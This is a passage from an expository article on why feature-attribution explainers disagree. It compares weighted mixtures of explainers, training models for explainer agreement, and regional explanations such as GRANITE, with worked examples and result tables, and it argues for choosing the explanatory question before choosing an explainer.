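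This is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the minimum. The weights can all go to a single explainer, so the best mixture can't have a higher infidelity than the best explainer in the set. In practice, the expectation is estimated from a sample of perturbations. The possible loss from estimating the weights this way shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

The model $2a + b + ab$ at $a = b = 1$ shows how the weights depend on the test. For $a$ and $b$ respectively, the removal scores are 3 and 2, and the Shapley values are 2.5 and 1.5. If the test sets $a$ alone, $b$ alone, and both to zero equally often, the best mixture is one third removal and two thirds Shapley. It gives scores of 2.67 and 1.67 and an infidelity of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for removal and 0.17 for Shapley. All the weight goes to removal if the test sets only one feature to zero at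 a time, and to Shapley if it always sets both to zero.

Decker and colleagues fitted the weights with 50 perturbations per image and evaluated them with 200 new ones. The table gives the infidelity for five image classifiers, with seven explainers to combine:

| Network | Best single explainer | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | **2.390** |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | **2.595** |
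| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | **0.443** |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | **0.335** |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | **0.335** |

The optimised weights improve on the best single explainer by 7 to 13 per cent. The plain average is worse than the best single explainer on every network, which is consistent with the squared-error formula.

Part of the gain carries over to other tests. The weights came from perturbations that blurred the image, and for ResNet18 they also gave the lowest infidelity when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image mean. But the combination optimised for infidelity did less well on a different test of the same network, which deleted the top 10 per cent of pixels. It scored −2.66, where lower is better, while guided backpropagation alone, a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, scored −3.09. The best combination, at −3.36,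 was optimised for stability under small changes to the input. Optimising for infidelity also made explanations less stable than the plain average on four of five networks. Decker and colleagues recommend optimising for both infidelity and stability by default, which did well on most tests, but the user still has to decide how much each one counts.

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so a combined explanation can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. The weights also vary from image to image, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A global impact score built from such explanations would average a different mixture for each input, and a feature could rise in the ranking because the mixture changed. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* combines rankings according to several quality measures, which leaves the same choice of measures to the user.

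Weighting the explainers differently can't correct an error they all share. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME and local Shapley values can't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. If so, a combination of the two would have the same problem, and their agreement would hide it.

### Training the model so that explainers agree

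The methods above leave the model alone and change the explanation. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model. During training, they add a term to the loss that rewards agreement between two explainers $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} \;-\; \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $s$ is the correlation between the two rankings and $p$ is the correlation between the raw scores. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides the weight between the two correlations. (The paper has a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that loss would reward disagreement.) Correlations don't depend on scale, so the scores need no rescaling. Ranks change in jumps and give no useful gradient for training,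 so a smooth approximation replaces them.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, rewarding agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. On California house prices, the share of feature pairs that these two explainers put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new data. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in training, from 56 to 79 per cent for SmoothGrad and LIME.

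The price is accuracy. With $\mu = 0.75$, the setting they used most, the test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a drop in accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, since people can interpret a linear model directly. Most of these networks meet that standard, but on the housing data the network loses half of its advantage over the linear model at $\lambda = 0.5$. With only the raw-score correlation in the training loss ($\mu = 0$), its accuracy falls to 80.3 per cent, below that of the linear model.

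Agreement probably spreads to other explainers because the training simplifies the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, without multiplying by distance. In a linear model, this average equals the gradient at the input. They measured how well a linear function fitted the network's output on random planes through the data, and the fit improved as $\lambda$ rose. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, improved the fit by a similar amount but hardly affected agreement, so a better linear fit isn't enough by itself to make explainers agree.

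A network could also learn to satisfy the agreement term by making both explanations uninformative. To check this, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random noise and recorded how often at least one noise feature appeared in an explainer's top five. They compared ordinary training with training at $\lambda = 0.5$ for six explainers on the three datasets. The rate fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons, stayed at zero in one and rose in five. All five increases were on the housing data, where accuracy had also fallen most. The largest was for SHAP, from 8.7 to 20.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that the training doesn't corrupt the explanations, but the housing results are a reason to doubt this. The test also can't detect errors in how the explainers rank the real features.

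Consensus training produces a different model, so even if the explanations are faithful to that model, a bank can't use them to explain a loan it has already refused. Because the model is trained to make explainers agree, disagreement between them also stops being useful as a warning sign.

*EXAGREE* (2024) searches among many almost equally accurate models for one whose explanation agrees with what the people involved expect. It explicitly treats the trade-off between this agreement and faithfulness. The approach is risky if the explanation is meant to show whether those expectations are wrong.

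### Splitting the data into regions

The interactions and dependence that make explainers disagree can be much weaker within part of the data than in the whole. In $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, $X_2$ is always 1 or −1. Among the cases with $X_2 = 1$, the model is $3X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4$, which has no interactions. If the explainer takes its masked values only from this region, the pure and full effects of $X_1$ are both $3x_1$. In the region with $X_2 = -1$, they are both $-3x_1$.

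The next table shows the prediction where every feature equals 1. Each entry gives the lowest and highest of six scores: pure, Shapley and full, each computed once with marginal masking and once with conditional masking.

| Reference data | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0.24 to 3 | 0 to 2.76 | 0 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | 3 | 0 | 0.24 to 3 | 0 to 2.76 | 0 |
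| $X_2 = 1$ and $X_3 = 1$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Splitting on $X_2$ removes the interaction. Splitting on $X_3$ as well removes the dependence between $X_3$ and $X_4$, because $X_3$ no longer varies. All six scores then agree for every feature. $X_4$ scores zero here because its value of 1 equals the region's average.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, find such regions with a decision tree, choosing splits that reduce interactions. GRANITE, the method from Herbinger and colleagues, extends the idea to dependence and to measures based on the model's error. The user picks two kinds of explanation that should agree, such as pure and full effects, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

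1. Take a sample of about 1,000 rows. For each feature, run the model on every combination of that feature's value from one row with the remaining values from another.
2. For each feature, try up to 40 thresholds, and calculate how much the two explanations disagree on each side.
3. Split the data at the threshold with the lowest total disagreement.
4. Repeat within each part until the tree reaches its maximum depth, the regions become too small, or hardly any disagreement is left.
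5. Work back up the tree and undo any split that reduces disagreement by less than a set penalty per region.

The first step takes ten million model outputs for ten features. The later steps reuse them, since changing the region only changes which outputs are averaged.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to models of hourly bicycle rentals. For gradient-boosted trees, the following share of the original disagreement remained on test data:

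| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects on the output | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Pure and full effects on the error | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Marginal and conditional pure effects on the output | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Marginal and conditional full effects on the error | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. Each row has its own objective, so removing interactions and dependence together may take more regions than the table shows.

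Part of any such reduction would occur even with random splits, because predictions within a small region lie closer to their average, which shrinks all the scores and the gaps between them. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees, which make the scores as small as possible. Across 60 models on six datasets, the ordinary trees produced the smallest scores, but Laberge and colleagues' trees left less disagreement, so they must have removed interactions as well. The GRANITE figures above have no such baseline.

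The regions can also be informative in themselves. In a random forest for the bicycle data, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, while SHAP ranked it fourth. Every tree that Laberge and colleagues trained on these data split on working days first. The hour of day had its largest effects at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. GRANITE found a further region, early mornings on working days, in which no feature had much effect. On the Adult census data, the trees for random forests first separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the predicted chance of a high income for married people and raised it for unmarried people, a difference that a single average would have obscured.

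### The price of regions

The reader has to study one ranking per region, along with the conditions that define each region. This is manageable for three or four regions, but a gradual interaction can require many more. Suppose $X_2$ in the term $3X_1X_2$ varied evenly between −1 and 1. Cutting its range into $K$ equal bands would reduce the typical gap between the pure and full effects of $X_1$ only to $1/K$ of its original size, so reducing the gap to 5 per cent would take 20 regions. The percentages in GRANITE's table may look better than this partly because the method can use squared gaps, which fall to $1/K^2$ of their original size.

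Splitting also moves part of the explanation out of the scores. In the region with $X_2 = 1$, the feature $X_2$ scores zero, although the prediction would drop from 6 to 0 if $X_2$ changed to −1. Its influence now appears only in the definition of the region. The bank that compared an applicant only with people from the same district exploited this effect. Readers can safely interpret a regional explanation only if the conditions defining the region appear next to the scores.

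Two equally good partitions can give opposite answers. Suppose the model is $3X_1X_2$, with both features distributed uniformly and independently between −1 and 1, and the prediction to be explained is at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$. If the tree splits on the sign of $X_2$, every explainer in the family gives $X_1$ a score of 0.75 and $X_2$ a score of 0. If it splits on the sign of $X_1$, they give $X_1$ a score of 0 and $X_2$ a score of 0.75. The explainers agree within each partition, but the choice of partition is now a source of disagreement.

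Leaving some interactions in place can reduce the number of regions. GRANITE can be set to remove only interactions among three or more features, and with this setting it needed just one split on the bicycle data, between working and non-working days. The user then sees the combined effect of hour and temperature in one plot for each kind of day.

Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, group features that interact and score each group as a whole. They prove that when the groups don't interact with each other, a single explanation is best on every faithfulness metric they consider. In the four-feature model, all six explainers give the groups $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_3, X_4\}$ a score of 3 each, since they don't have to split the credit within a group. An auditor who needs to know about $X_1$ alone would therefore learn little from the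 explanation.

*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) adapts the regional idea to text summarisation by dividing each article into segments. The segments are parts of a single input, so the result about additive regions doesn't directly apply. Regions also don't help when a gradient and a Shapley value differ for a curved function of one feature.

### Choosing the question first

All of these methods aim for agreement, but Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can help detect irregularities in a model or its data. They suggest reporting several global scores side by side to reveal interactions. For example, a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 3 show that $X_1$ works only together with another feature, which an average of 1.5 would hide. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) also describes incompatible explanations as an opportunity when they are faithful and the people involved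 want to cooperate.

The alternative is to decide what the explanation is for and then use the one explainer that computes it. For the four-feature model, again with every feature equal to 1, five reasonable questions have these answers:

| Question about the feature | Explainer | $X_1$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output rise if the feature rises slightly? | Gradient | 3 | 2 |
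| How much does the feature's value add, compared with typical values, if the others stay fixed? | Marginal full effect | 3 | 2 |
| What is its share of the difference from the average prediction? | Marginal Shapley value | 1.5 | 2 |
| How much does knowing only this feature change the expected prediction? | Conditional pure effect | 0 | 2.76 |
| How much does knowing it add if we already know the other features? | Conditional full effect | 3 | 0 |

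I think this is a better default than any of the remedies, because it keeps the model intact and gives each number a stated meaning. A rejected applicant who wants to improve their chances needs an answer to the first question. Someone deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting needs an answer to the last one, or to its counterpart for the model's error. The remedies can still help once the question is chosen. Averaging repeated runs reduces sampling error, and splitting the data can show where the answer differs between groups.

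Choosing the question also means choosing its details, such as the reference group. A bank should record the question, the reference data and the explainer before it computes any scores, and use the same ones for every applicant, so that it can't pick whichever version suits it.
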